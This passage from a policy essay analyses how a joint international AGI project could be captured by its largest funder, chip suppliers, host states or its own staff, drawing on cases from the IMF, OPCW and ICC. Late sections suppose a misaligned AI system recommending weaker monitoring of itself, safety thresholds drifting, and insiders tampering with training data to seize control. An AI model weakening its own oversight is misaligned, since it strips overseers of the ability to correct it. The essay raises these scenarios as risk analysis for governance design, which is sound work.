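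Copelovitch and Powers (2021) argue in *Do We Really Know What We Think We Know About the Politics* that the evidence for US control of lending depends heavily on one measure of closeness, how similarly two countries vote in the UN General Assembly. Between 1981 and 2017, the correlation between a borrower's distance from the United States on this measure and the size of its loan was only −0.07, and the correlation with the strictness of the conditions was −0.03. When they measured closeness by shared treaties or shared memberships in international organizations, some results reversed, with countries further from the United States more likely to get loans or getting larger ones. A borrower's average closeness to the five largest shareholders often explained the results as well as its closeness to the United States alone.

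The paper is a conference draft, its raw correlations don't account for how badly each country needed money, and it doesn't test the Security Council findings. But it does weaken the claim that the United States controls the IMF alone. The largest shareholders usually want similar things, so it is hard to tell American control from agreement among rich countries, and the difference may not matter much to a borrower.

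A joint AGI project could be more vulnerable than the IMF to pressure from its largest funder, which would have three times the vote share that the United States has in the IMF. If Stone is right that powerful states save informal pressure for high stakes, they would have many occasions to use it in an AGI project. The board could make this pressure more visible by requiring managers to record every government request and show it to all members, although officials could avoid this by talking in private.

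### Threats to stop paying

In 2002 the United States forced out José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat and the first director-general of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which inspects countries' chemical facilities. The members had reappointed him by acclamation in 2000, for a term ending in May 2005. The United States had one vote, like every other member. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, put the OPCW's 2002 budget at about $54 million, of which the United States paid about 22%, or $12 million.

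The US government accused Bustani of mismanaging the OPCW's money and staff. According to *Chemical Weapons Convention Chief Removed at U.S. Initiative* (Brugger, 2002), it also objected to his offering the organization's inspectors for work in Iraq. Bustani replied that the members had given him too little money, and said Washington wanted somebody "more obedient".

After diplomacy failed, the United States brought a no-confidence motion against the director-general to the OPCW's executive council in March. It got 17 votes, with 5 against and 18 abstentions, well short of the required two thirds of all council members. The United States then called a special conference of the member states, which voted 48 to 7 on April 22 to dismiss him, with 43 abstentions. Abstentions did not count toward the two thirds required at the conference, so the motion passed with 87%. Just under half of the 98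 delegations had supported it, so it would have failed under the council's rule.

*Summary of Meeting Between Ambassador Don Mahley and U.S. Staff Members* (2002) is an informal account of a March meeting between the American ambassador and US citizens on the OPCW staff. According to this account, he told them that the United States would pay nothing more unless Bustani resigned, and that it was prepared to "bring the Organization down". By then, the European Union had concluded that Bustani should leave for the good of the organization.

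The account is secondhand, but other reports support it. An OPCW official told Brugger about implicit threats to withhold payments. The Christian Science Monitor's *US diplomatic might irks nations* reported similar hints, and added that the United States still owed half of its 2002 contribution. After the vote, a senior American official was confident that the United States would pay it very soon. Bob Rigg, who resigned from the OPCW in protest, later wrote that the organization had no financial reserves worth mentioning.

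Mahley (2002), in *Statement for Special Conference of States Parties*, blamed Bustani for deficit spending and for failing to give members reliable financial information. Some governments may have voted against Bustani because they agreed. Mahley also said that Bustani had privately offered to let the United States choose his next deputy if that would make the conference unnecessary. If he did make the offer, it shows how much power the United States had over him as the largest funder.

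Bustani sued, and in July 2003 the International Labour Organization's Administrative Tribunal ruled his dismissal unlawful (*Judgment No. 2232*). The judges held that an organization's members can't dismiss its head whenever they like, because officials would then be vulnerable to political pressure. Members might be able to dismiss a head for grave misconduct, but only after a fair hearing before an independent body. The tribunal awarded Bustani his pay up to May 2005, minus any severance he had received, plus €50,000 in moral damages and €5,000 in costs.

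José Bustani, the dismissed head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), hadn't asked for his job back, and the members had found a successor long before the tribunal ruled in his favor. The OPCW had to pay the damages, so most of the cost fell on members other than the United States. The judges noted his complaint about the American threat to withhold money, but didn't rule on it because they had already found the dismissal unlawful on other grounds. A similar judgment might encourage the director of an AGI project to resist pressure, but it would probably come too late to affect any decision about the technology.

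The other members could have covered the $12 million if they had wanted to keep Bustani. Members of an AGI project couldn't easily replace the United States' contribution. Forethought estimates that the largest training run will cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, and under MacAskill's allocation of shares, the United States would owe $520 billion of that. Selling equity in stages would also give the United States a new opportunity to make demands before each large run.

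The United States has shown that it will leave international organizations. In January 2025 it gave notice of withdrawal from the World Health Organization, and that July it announced it would leave UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, for the third time. Its threats to leave an AGI project would therefore be believable, especially if it thought its own companies could continue the work alone.

Founders could weaken such threats by asking members to pay for several years in advance or by building up a reserve. Under Intelsat's agreement, according to the UK Foreign Office's text, a departing member still had to pay what it owed and a further sum for contracts already signed. A member that fell three months behind with its payments lost its rights, including its vote. Rules like these work best while the funder still needs something from the project. They would do little against a government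 that could seize the data centers on its own territory. If the project earned enough to cover its own costs, the funder's threat would lose much of its force, but so would the same threat from any other member.

### Would the United States join on weaker terms?

MacAskill defends the 52% share on grounds of feasibility. He thinks the most likely alternative to a joint project is that the US dominates AI anyway, so allies should accept some influence over an American-led project rather than almost none. Part of this argument is supported by Stone's theory, which holds that a powerful country with good alternatives can't credibly promise to follow rules that hurt it when it cares intensely about the outcome. If the formal rules constrain it too much, it will get around them or leave.

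The United States could have built the Intelsat satellite system alone. It had the technology, COMSAT had raised $200 million from investors, and the company had ordered the first satellite before the agreement. The government still chose an international organization and accepted rules that required allied votes for important decisions. According to Forethought, it did so mainly for political reasons. It wanted to win over developing countries during the Cold War, and a system imposed by one country would have undermined that aim. It also needed other countries to allow ground stations and agree on radio frequencies.

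In later negotiations the United States accepted a 40% cap on its vote, and it joined the IMF and the OPCW with far less than a majority. This suggests that it wants to be able to protect its most important interests, but does not insist on being able to outvote everyone else. A veto is enough to protect those interests, and under a two-thirds rule a country can block a decision with just over a third of the votes. MacAskill's plan gives the United States more votes than that, which would let it impose ordinary decisions on everyone else.

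These precedents may still overstate how willing an AGI project's largest funder would be to share control. In 1964 both sides expected the American lead in satellites to shrink, so the United States gave up relatively little by promising to renegotiate later. An AGI project's largest funder might expect its lead to grow, and would then have less reason to accept limits on its power. It would also be giving up control of something far more valuable than a telephone network. But the United States depends on its allies more for AI than it did for satellites, which gives them more bargaining power.

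MacAskill writes that under his plan "the US still controls the vast majority of what happens", so the allies have room to ask for more. They could insist that the treaty include the founders' condition and extend it to the budget, the choice of managers and the cap on training. The United States would keep its veto under those terms. If it refused, the allies would have good reason to ask which of those decisions it wanted to make without them.

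## Control by chip suppliers, cloud companies and host states

A joint project could have fair voting rules and still lose control of its work to whoever supplies its chips, computing or electricity. If the board voted to keep a model running, the host state could still stop it by cutting off the data center's electricity. A supplier or host state would rarely need to cut anything off, since managers who knew what it could do would try not to provoke it.

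How much a supplier can demand depends on what it can stop. A government that blocks new chips slows the project's growth, but machines already installed keep working. A cloud company or host state can shut down work that is under way.

### From lithography to electricity

The chip supply chain begins with ASML's lithography machines, which use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light to project the finest circuit patterns onto silicon wafers. The Dutch government licenses ASML's exports and, under US pressure, has never let the company ship an EUV machine to China. The US government also has direct leverage over ASML because the company makes key parts of its light sources in San Diego.

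TSMC, mostly in Taiwan, uses these machines to build up the circuits layer by layer, which takes about three months. Samsung and Intel also have advanced factories, but engineers would have to redesign a chip substantially before either could make it. New factories take years to build and bring into production. TSMC announced its first Arizona plant in May 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024.

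AI accelerators, the chips used to train and run large models, need stacks of high-bandwidth memory next to the processor. Nearly all of this memory comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. Nvidia, an American company, designs most accelerators. Its main rivals outside China, including AMD and Google, are also American, so a project that switched from Nvidia to one of them would still depend on US export rules.

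A cloud company may then operate the finished machines, and its staff would install the updates and hold the administrator passwords. Amazon, Google and Microsoft control about 70% of Europe's cloud market, according to Cybernews' *US sanctions on the ICC strengthen the case for European tech sovereignty*. The electricity usually comes from a local grid that the host state regulates, and the state's police can enter the building.

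The times in this table are rough estimates based on how long similar projects and deliveries have taken. A government in a crisis might shorten some of them.

| Input | Governments with most control | Time to replace the supplier | When a cutoff would hurt |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | Netherlands, United States | Ten years or more | After a year or two, or within months if ASML also stopped repairs |
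| Chip fabrication | Taiwan, United States | Three to five years | As soon as deliveries stop |
| High-bandwidth memory | South Korea, United States | Two to three years | Within months, as stocks run out |
| Accelerator design | United States | One to three years | At the next order |
| Cloud operation | United States | Several months to a year, if others have spare chips | Within minutes or days |
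| Electricity | Host state | Several years for a large new power plant | At once, or within days if there are backup generators |
| Site | Host state | One to three years | The same day |

If a project had been quadrupling its computing power every year, a year without chip deliveries would leave it with about a quarter of the computing power it had planned. But it would still have almost all the chips it had when deliveries stopped. Even if 5% of them failed each year, 86% would still be working after three years.

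Withholding chips is a weaker threat against a project with an exclusive mandate. If deliveries stopped, the project would move more slowly, which some of its members might welcome, but it would have no legal rivals to fall behind, as a company in a race would. The threat also weakens as the project acquires more chips. Once it had AGI, it could keep improving its algorithms on the chips it already had, though a shortage would limit its experiments.

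### The International Criminal Court and Microsoft

Cutting off services can do damage much sooner. The clearest recent case involves the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague, which prosecutes war crimes and other grave offenses. The United States isn't a member and objects to the court's investigations of Americans and Israelis. In February 2025 it imposed sanctions that barred American companies from most dealings with the chief prosecutor, Karim Khan.

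That May, the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft email and moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss provider (*Life under sanctions*). Microsoft (2025) acknowledged the "disconnection of its sanctioned official from Microsoft services" but said it had never stopped or suspended its services to the court. In February 2026, Microsoft executive Hugh Milward told British MPs that cutting Khan off had been the ICC's decision (Business and Trade Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026). One of the MPs replied that Khan was unlikely to have chosen to stop using his own account.

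Microsoft later apologized and asked the committee to correct an inaccuracy in its evidence, but maintained that the court decides which of its users have access, according to Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence*. The two sides disagree about who disconnected Khan, but neither disputes that the disconnection resulted from the sanctions. If an organization removes its own official's access to stay within the supplier's legal limits, the supplier can truthfully say that it never cut off the organization.

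In November 2025, before Milward gave his evidence, the court was replacing Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source package from a company that the German government owns. Open Source For You's *International Criminal Court Drops Microsoft 365 For Open Source openDesk Platform* (2025) gives the number of workstations as about 1,800. By September 2026 the court had stopped using Microsoft's software and had paid staff months in advance, according to Nieuws.nl's *ICC bereidt zich voor op meer sancties VS, gestopt met Microsoft* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. The exit may not have been complete, because in late August the court was still seeking to renew an add-on for SharePoint, Microsoft's document system, according to the procurement notice *Nintex for SharePoint on Premise Subscription Edition (renewal) Request for EOI* (2026).

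On October 9, 2026, the United States extended the sanctions to the court itself. National Law Review's *U.S. Sanctions the International Criminal Court Itself* describes the licenses that came with them. One lets the court keep receiving members' contributions and paying salaries and rent until April 7, 2027. The State Department has said it may adjust this period depending on whether member states make "meaningful progress" on American concerns. Another license, for cloud services and business software, has no end date. A government can therefore use licenses to keep an organization running while pressuring its members.

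According to Cybernews, Peter Harrell, a visiting scholar at Georgetown University, thinks the software license is meant to avoid giving Europeans another reason to abandon American technology. If he is right, the fear of losing customers limits how hard the United States will press. This would protect an AGI project less than it protects the court, which replaced its word processors in a year, because the project couldn't replace its accelerators that quickly. The license also doesn't authorize exports that US law otherwise restricts, including exports of advanced AI chips.

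Sanctions can also reach an organization through non-American companies. The National Law Review warns that foreign firms risk sanctions if they give the court material or technological support. A Dutch internet provider had already said it would take no more orders from the court, according to PublicSpaces' *Brief aan de Tweede Kamer* (2026), an open letter from a group that campaigns for independent digital services.

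The letter also describes what happened to Autistici/Inventati, an Italian host of activist websites, after the United States sanctioned it on August 26. Two days later, the American registry that runs the .org domain blocked the host's address. On September 8 its Italian bank gave it ten days' notice. The host had prepaid for two years of cloud service but shut down anyway, mainly for fear of further sanctions. PublicSpaces opposes the sanctions. A small volunteer host is also easier to frighten than a project backed by several governments. Still, the pressure spread from an American registry to an Italian bank in less than two weeks.

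Individuals are vulnerable too. According to Cybernews, Kimberly Prost, a Canadian judge at the ICC, lost her Dutch and Canadian credit cards after the United States imposed sanctions on her, and Amazon and Google began to cut off her services. A director of an AGI project would know that a government could do the same to anyone who defied it.

### What a host state could seize

The Netherlands has tried to protect the ICC, but in early November it was still looking for a way to maintain the court's international payments. The Hague Insider's *The Hague races to secure ICC payments as US sanctions deadline looms* (2026) reports that the Dutch foreign minister called the task "challenging". A friendly host state is therefore not enough to protect an organization whose bank and suppliers are under someone else's control.

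A host state can also act against machines on its territory at another government's request. According to PublicSpaces' *Vervolgbrief aan de Tweede Kamer* (2026), which cites the newspaper NRC, Amsterdam police seized one of Autistici/Inventati's servers after an American request for legal assistance. PublicSpaces says the seizure happened without any clear review. A treaty organization would normally have more legal protection than a private hosting provider, but police could physically reach its machines just as easily.

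Governments can also take over whole companies. In September 2025 the Dutch government used a 1952 law to take control of major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in the Netherlands. China responded by blocking exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, and carmakers soon ran short of its cheap but essential chips. The Dutch government suspended its order after seven weeks. It had the legal power to intervene, but China could do serious economic damage in response.

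The most dangerous host in MacAskill's plan is the United States, where he would put half of the project's computing power, partly because American electricity is cheaper and easier to expand. He worries that the United States might seize full control of the data centers once AGI existed, and proposes shutdown switches and split model weights to prevent it. Without such protections, a seizure would give the United States half the machines, and probably the companies and many of the engineers who knew how to run them. The other members would have the remaining half, spread over as many as eight countries.

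### Could supplier states restrain the United States?

MacAskill also sees the supply chain as a source of power for the smaller founders. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea could press the United States to join by threatening to withhold accelerators, EUV machines or other essential equipment, or to supply China instead. He admits that many such threats look unlikely today, but he thinks governments would behave very differently if they believed that AGI was close and that they might lose all their power to whoever built it. He adds that the threats might not need to be very credible, since his plan leaves the United States in control of most decisions.

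The United States could respond with threats of its own. Its export rules can cover goods that foreign companies make with American technology or equipment, even if the goods never enter the country. In May 2020 the United States applied these rules to the Chinese company Huawei, and that September TSMC stopped shipping to Huawei, then its second-largest customer. Chip factories in Taiwan and South Korea still rely on American design software and on machines from companies such as Applied Materials and Lam Research. The United States could also withhold the light-source parts that ASML makes in San Diego.

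Carrying out these threats would hurt the United States as well. If it stopped TSMC's factories, Nvidia would have very few chips to sell. Each side therefore has a reason to settle, but some could hold out longer than others. ASML sends most of its EUV machines to Taiwan and South Korea, so the Netherlands could do little to reduce American chip supplies unless it stopped supplying factories there too. Even then, the machines already installed would keep producing chips until spare parts ran out.

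South Korea could do damage sooner by withholding memory, and Taiwan could do it even sooner by withholding the chips themselves. Both depend on the United States for military support against a hostile neighbor. MacAskill leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join, so the founders would lack their best way to cut off the supply of new chips quickly.

A threat to withhold supplies can work against the United States. In October 2025 China announced sweeping export controls on rare earths, a group of metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. Three weeks later the United States agreed to lower one of its tariffs and suspend a rule that had extended its export restrictions to many subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. China suspended its new controls in return. But China dominates rare-earth processing and doesn't depend on American protection,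 so the case is better evidence of what large rivals can do than of what small allies can do.

Allies have been cautious about defending the ICC. Five of MacAskill's eight other founders (Canada, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom) joined a statement against the October sanctions (Quell, 2026, *‘Piece by piece’*). The European Union has a "blocking statute", a law that can forbid European companies from complying with foreign sanctions. The Dutch foreign minister called it the "nuclear option", and in November PublicSpaces still described great reluctance to use it. Governments that hesitate to shield a court in one of their own cities might also hesitate to halt the chip trade. MacAskill could reply that they would have far more at stake in AGI than they have in the court.

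The supplier states' threat is most believable before the project starts, if they make it together and ask for something modest, such as a veto over deployment. It weakens once the United States has the chips. MacAskill's draft also makes the right to buy frontier chips a benefit of membership, so a supplier that broke with the project could lose access to chips its own industries needed.

### Making the project harder to cut off

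Stockpiles delay the effects of a supply cutoff. Huawei built up a large store of chips before the 2020 deadline and was still using some of them years later, though its revenue fell 29% in 2021, partly because it had sold its Honor phone brand. But an AGI project that planned to quadruple its computing power in a year would need spare chips with three times the computing power it already had. These would go out of date in a warehouse, so in practice the project would install them sooner. Reserves of spare parts, generator fuel and cash are cheaper, and more useful against a sudden cutoff.

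Having several suppliers helps if different governments control them. A project that rented machines from Amazon, Google and Microsoft could survive the failure of any one company, but a single US order could stop all three. Memory chips offer a little more protection because two of the three main producers are South Korean and one is American. Members could pay for a second source of accelerators outside the United States, but TSMC might still have to make them, and its factories use American equipment.

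Owning the data centers would remove the cloud company's power to cancel a contract, but the project would also need its own people to run the machines. The Dutch government faced this problem in 2026, when it blocked an American company from buying Solvinity, which manages the platform for the country's digital identity system. The servers were already in government data centers, according to ABC Color's *Países Bajos solo permitirá a empresas europeas gestionar su sistema de identidad* (2026), but officials worried that US law might still let American authorities obtain data or influence the system.

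Milward told the MPs that Microsoft sells a version of its cloud that some customers can run disconnected for a time. Fortune reported that the company has also promised to fight in court any order to halt its European cloud operations. A lawsuit might take months, and the company could have to obey the order in the meantime.

A host state could seize machines on its territory even if the project owned them, so the machines' location matters more than their ownership. If no country hosted more than a fifth of the computing power, a seizure by one host would leave the project with at least 80% of it, compared with 50% after an American seizure under MacAskill's plan. Spreading the machines across countries would raise the project's electricity costs and make it harder to combine distant sites for one very large training run.

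A treaty could oblige members to keep supplying the project, but governments often claim an exception for national security. When World Trade Organization panels ruled against American steel and aluminum tariffs in 2022, the United States said it would not let them decide matters of its essential security. A duty to supply would be stronger if members issued long-term export licenses at the start and had to give two years' notice before withdrawing them. MacAskill would let members contribute goods and services as well as money, so the charter could also tie a supplier's shares and votes to its deliveries. A country that stopped deliveries would then lose influence over the project just when it was seeking more. A country that hosted half the data centers could still ignore this penalty if it was prepared to seize the computers in them.

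## Staff autonomy, mission creep and institutional self-interest

Even if no funder or host state dominated a joint project, its staff could end up controlling it without anyone planning it. Political scientists have two main theories of how the secretariats of international organizations drift from what their members want. The first focuses on incentives and information. In the second, staff gain authority from their expertise and may sincerely believe they are doing what the members asked.

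### Delegation

In principal-agent theory, which comes from economics, a principal (such as a client) gives an agent (such as a lawyer) authority to act on its behalf, but the agent knows more about the work and may want something different. Hawkins, Lake and colleagues apply this theory to governments and international organizations in *Delegation under anarchy* (2006). They define delegation as a conditional grant of authority, limited in time or scope, that the principal can revoke. Member states try to control an organization's staff by choosing suitable people, monitoring them and punishing disobedience, but these methods take resources and work imperfectly.

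Hawkins and colleagues distinguish discretion, autonomy and slack, which people often confuse. Staff have discretion when members set a goal and deliberately let staff choose the method. Autonomy is how far staff can act independently once all the controls are in place, whether or not members intended it. UN weapons inspectors in Iraq, for example, had wide discretion over which sites to visit but little autonomy, because the United States and other Security Council members constantly pressed them for particular results. Slack is independent action that members don't want. It includes shirking, where staff make too little effort, and slippage, where they move policy toward their own preferences. Slippage is the bigger worry in an AGI project, since its engineers would probably work very hard.

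Mission creep is the gradual spread of an organization's work beyond the tasks its founders gave it. This spread isn't slack if the members asked for it. Institutional self-interest is the staff's stake in their careers and in the organization's budget, standing and survival. It is only a motive, so an engineer who wants her project to continue may still report its failures honestly.

Members sometimes want staff to be independent. Politicians who set interest rates are tempted to cut them before an election, so a promise of low inflation is easier to believe when the central bank takes no orders from politicians. The political scientist Tana Johnson points out in *The Making of Global Governance* (2014) that such independence has to be hard to reverse to make the promise credible.

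Staff at an AGI project would need some independence, as central bankers do, so that testers could call a model dangerous even when the largest funder wanted to release it. A central bank usually has a target, such as 2% inflation, and anyone can look up whether the bank has met it. But nobody has a comparable measure of whether an AI system is safe, so the board would struggle to tell when staff were using their independence well.

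### Disagreement among the members

Staff have more discretion when the members disagree. Suppose nine governments sit on the board with one vote each, and they disagree about how long to test a model before release. One wants one month, another wants two, and so on up to nine. The staff set the period and want it to be short, but the board can overrule them. If that takes five votes, the staff can't go below five months, because at least five governments would vote to lengthen anything shorter. If it takes six votes, the staff can choose four months, since only five governments want longer, and if it takes eight, they can choose two months.

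MacAskill's plan requires six of nine founders to agree to major decisions. This restrains the United States, but a similar rule for overruling the staff would make their mistakes harder to correct. The charter could avoid this by requiring the board's approval before the staff act. MacAskill's draft requires this for deployment, so a divided board would delay a release. But the board couldn't vote on every experiment or every change to the monitoring software, so the staff's decisions on those would still be hard to overrule.

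Johnson (2016), in *The Agency of Multilateral Organizations*, adds that officials find it easier to act together than governments do, because they share a stake in the organization. She doesn't think this is always bad, because governments look after their own populations, while international staff may care more about the problem they are working on. Hawkins and colleagues doubt that international organizations are inherently harder to control than domestic government agencies.

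### Authority from expertise

In *The Politics, Power, and Pathologies of International Organizations* (1999), Barnett and Finnemore object that principal-agent theory has to assume what staff want. Many officials at NATO and the Organization for Security and Cooperation in Europe opposed the expansion of their own organizations, although economists often assume that officials want bigger budgets and more territory.

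Barnett and Finnemore argue that staff have authority because people see them as neutral experts applying rules. This lets them define the categories everyone else uses. The UN refugee agency's definition of a refugee, for example, affects thousands of people, and its staff have often made decisions about refugees without consulting them. An AGI project's staff would decide what counts as a dangerous capability or an adequate test. They might also have to judge whether a system counts as AGI, which under MacAskill's draft would start the five-year deadline for agreeing on permanent arrangements.

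The same reliance on rules and specialists can make an organization work against its own mission. Barnett and Finnemore describe five ways this happens, which the table pairs with possible equivalents in a joint project.

| Failure | Example from an existing organization | Possible equivalent in a joint project |
|---|---|---|
| Procedures become goals | UN officials held elections in unstable countries because elections had come to signal success | Staff treat a pass on a fixed set of tests as proof of safety |
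| Staff use one method everywhere | Critics say the IMF prescribed its Latin American remedy for a different crisis in Asia | Staff use tests designed for chatbots on systems that run laboratories |
| Exceptions become normal | The UN refugee agency gradually lowered its barriers to sending refugees home | Staff accept slightly worse safety results with each new model |
| Staff become insulated | World Bank economists described Lesotho in terms that suited the Bank's methods | Engineers with similar training dismiss outsiders' objections |
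| Departments have conflicting aims | The refugee agency's legal staff and regional offices disagreed about risky returns | Safety staff and product staff give the board incompatible advice |

Barnett and Finnemore expect some of this in any bureaucracy, but more where the mission is vague, feedback is weak and one profession dominates. A joint project could easily have all three problems. An exclusive mandate would remove competitors who might expose its mistakes, and a good safety record would prove little if disasters were rare but severe. After a hundred releases without a disaster, the chance of disaster could still be as high as about 3% per release, at the usual 95% confidence level.

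Barnett and Finnemore's examples illustrate what can go wrong but don't measure how often it does. They knew of no study of exceptions becoming normal in international organizations, so they borrowed the idea from research on the Challenger space shuttle accident. Their book *Rules for the World* (2004) makes the broader argument. *When Do International Organizations Engage in Agency Slack?* (Heldt, Mello and colleagues, 2022) provides more systematic evidence. It compares sixteen UN institutions and finds two different combinations of conditions that led to slack, so fixing one weakness might not be enough.

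The theories suggest different remedies. If the problem is incentives, the board can improve its monitoring and change what it rewards. But if staff sincerely believe in what they are doing, monitors from the same profession may share their blind spots, so the board would also need monitors with other training.

### Mission creep at the World Bank

The World Bank began with postwar reconstruction and loans for roads, ports and power plants. Jessica Einhorn, a former managing director of the Bank, described in *The World Bank's Mission Creep* (Foreign Affairs, 2001) how its work had expanded to include education, fighting corruption, AIDS, biodiversity and the rebuilding of the Balkans.

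Einhorn explains how the World Bank could take on more and more work without anyone abandoning its original mission. Economists found that literacy and good government helped economies grow, so the Bank could treat them as inputs to development, and each new input became another task. Every program also acquired supporters who resisted cutting it.

The staff weren't the only cause of the World Bank's mission creep. Einhorn describes pressure from governments and campaigners, and the Carnegie Endowment (1999) blamed disagreement about the Bank's basic purpose and weaknesses in how its members governed it. CSIS's *The World Bank and the International Monetary Fund Should Do Less to Achieve More* similarly criticizes shareholders' changing priorities, and notes that in 2023 the Bank's president set out its mission in five categories with 18 subcategories. These are critics' accounts, and none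 separates the staff's influence from the members'. Mission creep is therefore weak evidence that staff have escaped control, though it shows that a founding purpose can fail to limit an organization's work.

Staff in an AGI project could easily make the argument from inputs. They could say that they need stronger models to study the dangers of strong models or to defend members against illegal projects elsewhere, and that medical products would help keep the public's support. Each claim might be true, but together they would let a project founded for safety justify almost any increase in capability.

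### Staff who design new organizations

Staff can also shape organizations other than their own. In a random sample of 180 international organizations, Johnson found that officials from existing organizations had helped design 65%. Governments did all the designing before 1945, but officials took part in about 40% of cases from 1945 to 1949 and roughly 55% to 80% in the decades since. Their involvement ranged from supplying information to creating a body almost alone, so the 65% figure doesn't mean that officials controlled the design in most cases.

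Johnson then examined how far governments dominated each organization's funding, how often they held oversight meetings, whether they had vetoes, and whether they chose all the delegates. *Are states losing control to IOs?* (Busby, 2015), a review of her book, reports that the probability of at least one oversight meeting a year was 46 percentage points lower when officials designed an organization with little or no input from governments. Governments may leave the design to officials when they care less about the outcome, which could also explain the difference. Johnson tested for this with statistical controls and by matching similar organizations, though these methods can't rule out every other difference between organizations.

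She expects staff to have less influence when the issue is security or when a cohesive group of capable governments negotiates. For example, a small group of rich democracies designed the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, with almost no help from international officials, and they kept tight control of it. The founding of an AGI project would probably meet both conditions.

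But governments would be less able to design whatever came later. They might ask the project's staff to draft plans for a testing agency or for an office to license outside developers. MacAskill's treaty is temporary, and by the time governments negotiated its replacement, the staff could understand the technology far better than any of them, so even a government that had insisted on close supervision in the first charter might not know what supervision to ask for in the next.

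### A safety project with reasons to keep building

A board member who doubted the staff's safety report would normally consult an independent expert. Under an exclusive mandate there would be few to ask, because the only people outside the project who had worked with a comparable system would be former employees. Their knowledge would soon be out of date, and secrecy agreements might stop them from sharing it.

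The project's AI systems would probably write the board's briefing papers, summarize test results and recommend how to monitor the systems themselves. An honest system could still repeat its trainers' assumptions about which risks matter, and a badly aligned one could recommend weaker checks. The board could seek a second opinion from an AI system built outside the project. MacAskill's cap of $10^{27}$ FLOP would allow fairly capable outside systems, but the MAGIC proposal's cap of $10^{24}$ would allow only much weaker ones.

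The budget would also favor continued development. Under MacAskill's proposal, the project would sell equity in stages to pay for larger training runs, so staff would raise money when they had something bigger to build. During a two-year pause there would be no new run to finance, and many training engineers would have little to do. In The Globalist's *Martin Wolf Vs. the World Bank* (2004), the economic journalist Martin Wolf describes a similar problem at the Bank. He thought it was committed to lending almost regardless of conditions in the borrowing country, because it had money to offer and could hardly admit that money would often make little difference. An organization that specializes in building larger models may find it just as hard to admit that building the next one is a bad idea.

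Staff can also defeat a board by threatening to leave. In November 2023 the nonprofit board that controlled OpenAI dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of the roughly 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft, and Altman was back within five days. Many employees had a financial stake in the company's growth, but many also thought the board had failed to justify its decision. A joint project with an exclusive mandate would weaken this threat, because its engineers would have no rival frontier lab to join. They could still stop work, and few people would have the skills to replace them.

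Safety standards could slip without a confrontation and without insiders deliberately trying to seize control. Suppose the rule is to stop if monitors miss more than 1% of harmful actions in tests. The staff make an exception for a promising model that is slightly over the limit, and from then on they accept any model with a miss rate up to a tenth higher than the last one's. After ten increases of a tenth, the accepted rate is about 2.6%, although nobody approved a large change.

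### Closing the project

Barnett and Finnemore observe that governments often leave failing international organizations in place. Johnson, in *An Abdication of Global Governance?* (2013), writes that such institutions "rarely die". Exceptions include the League of Nations, which dissolved itself in 1946 after failing to prevent a world war, and Comecon, the Soviet bloc's economic organization, which closed in 1991 as the bloc fell apart. It took enormous political upheavals to end them, and criticism alone tends to achieve less. According to IDEAs, a network of development economists, Einhorn called in 2006 for an end to the International Bank for Reconstruction and Development, the World Bank's original lending arm, but it is still lending twenty years later.

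An AGI project's staff would have better arguments against closure than most officials do. Hospitals and armies might depend on its systems, and closing it could restart the race that governments had created it to prevent. Someone would also have to guard or destroy the model weights. Because these problems are real, governments couldn't dismiss the staff's objections as self-interest, even when self-interest partly motivated them. Founders could give the charter an expiry date so that supporters had to win a vote to keep the project open, but the same arguments would come up then.

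### Could the members cut off the money?

Busby doubts that governments are losing control to international staff, because governments can withhold money, take the work elsewhere, or replace an organization's leaders. His example is the Global Fund, which pays for programs against AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria. In 2011 its own audits found that recipients had diverted modest amounts of money. Under pressure led by the United States, the board created the post of general manager, and the executive director, Michel Kazatchkine, resigned. A former head of the US government's AIDS program replaced him.

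Replacing an international organization's leader doesn't always change what the organization does. In 2002 the Bush administration campaigned against a second term for the American chair of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science. The administration's preferred candidate, an Indian economist, won the election and promptly criticized American environmental policy. Johnson notes that two other international organizations supply part of the panel's budget, which makes an American threat to withhold money less effective. A secretariat with several sources of income is harder to punish, though governments can regain some control by giving money only for purposes they choose.

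A successful AGI project could go further and fund itself from its earnings. If it cost $500 billion a year and earned $100 billion, its members would have to supply the other 80% of the budget. A member that provided half of their contributions could then threaten to withhold 40% of the budget. If earnings rose to $400 billion, that member could withhold only 10%, and at $500 billion it would have nothing to withhold.

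But the members could still control money that the project earned. The US Federal Reserve pays its expenses mainly from interest on its assets, so Congress doesn't vote on its annual budget, though Congress can change the law that governs the Fed. An AGI project's charter could instead send all revenue to an account that the staff couldn't use without the board's approval, even if the project no longer needed the members' taxes. Under MacAskill's draft, however, the United States alone would hold this power.

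The members might also be reluctant to cut the project's budget. Under MacAskill's proposal, shareholders would receive profits, and a government that had come to rely on that income would have a reason to oppose a pause. The staff could make cuts more painful by offering to reduce safety work first. American officials call this the Washington Monument ploy, after the threat to close a popular landmark when Congress cuts the parks budget. A budget cut would also take time to work, because a trained model can keep running as long as it has chips and electricity.

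Under Hawkins and colleagues' definition, members have delegated authority only if they can take it back. If the staff could finance the project and nobody else could run its systems, the members might formally keep that right but be unable to use it. To prevent this, the charter could give the board its own technical staff, with enough access and practice to take over the systems or shut them down safely. It could also guarantee salaries during a pause and fund the testers several years ahead, whether or not the project trained a new model. Staff would then have less financial reason to keep building, but many of the engineers would still want to, because they would have joined to build AGI.

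## Seizure of control by a small group inside the project

In a deliberate takeover, a few people decide to use the project's systems for themselves and hide this from everyone else. Staff can also let safety standards slip over several years without any of them wanting power. A careful look at the records would usually reveal this because nobody is concealing it, but people planning a takeover would try to control what the reviewers see.

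A director could demand unrestricted access to the systems and decide which teams get computing power. Engineers could tamper with the training data or code. An official whom a member government lends to the project for a few years might still take orders from that government.

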